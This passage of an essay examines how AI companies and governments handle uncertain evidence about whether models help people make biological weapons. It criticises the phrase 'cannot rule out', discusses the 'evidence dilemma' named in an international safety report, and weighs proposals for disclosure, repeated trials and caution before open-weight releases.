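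This made sense as a reason to act. Righetti explains that companies used to dismiss the danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. By early 2025 the models were doing better than experts, and that argument no longer worked. Proof that the models were dangerous was slow to arrive, since the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show a danger will have none ready when it does. If missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm, under the decision rule it also makes sense to act at a low probability.

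Readers learn almost nothing about what a model can do from the phrase "cannot rule out." Ten failures in ten attempts can't rule out a success rate of 20%, and 1,000 failures in 1,000 attempts can't rule out one of 0.2%. A company could truthfully use the phrase about nearly any model, whether it had tested the model thoroughly or not at all.

Critics of hype can therefore object that the phrase is itself a kind of hype. People who read that a company can't rule out that its model helps to make weapons will probably picture a model that does, and be impressed by the company that built it. Yet the company has claimed nothing that a later test could refute. Hong and colleagues ran such a test and found no clear uplift, but an article about their result is unlikely to reach everyone who saw the original warning.

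The objection is fair, and the trial shows how one-sided the phrase can be. Its main result can't rule out that models more than doubled the success rate, but it also can't rule out that they cut it by three quarters, since the interval starts at 0.24. Companies and sceptics both use the uncertainty selectively if they mention only the end of the interval that suits them.

This doesn't make the precautions wrong. The companies had to decide before the trial, and its result is still compatible with a modest effect, or with a larger one for newer models or more experienced users. But a company could separate its decision from the finding. It could write: "Our model beat experts on written virology questions. We have not tested whether it helps novices in a laboratory. We have switched on filters because a mistake could do great harm." Readers would then learn what the company knows, what it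 doesn't know and why it acted anyway. This wording is less exciting than saying that a danger can't be ruled out, but it is specific enough that someone could later show part of it was false.

Governments face the same problem with less information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly. Officials may get stuck with rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

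That account describes both mistakes fairly, without downplaying or exaggerating AI. But an official can't use it to make a decision without knowing how likely the harm is and how bad each mistake would be. A government can also use a dilemma without numbers to justify whatever it already wanted to do, citing the danger of acting too early if it opposes regulation or the danger of waiting if it favors regulation.

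*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats the dilemma from an earlier edition of the international report as a reason to collect better evidence. It considers requiring companies to disclose more, giving outside researchers access to models, and setting up a system for reporting incidents. It also notes that the international report records where experts disagree as well as agree, which guards against the kind of understatement found in climate assessments.

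Rules can also allow for evidence that arrives late. Righetti suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using quick tests in between. If a trial then shows that a model's safeguards are too weak, the company can tighten them as long as it still controls the model. It can't do that with a model that anyone can download and keep. A company or regulator would need stronger evidence before such a release, because they couldn't fix a problem that the tests had missed.
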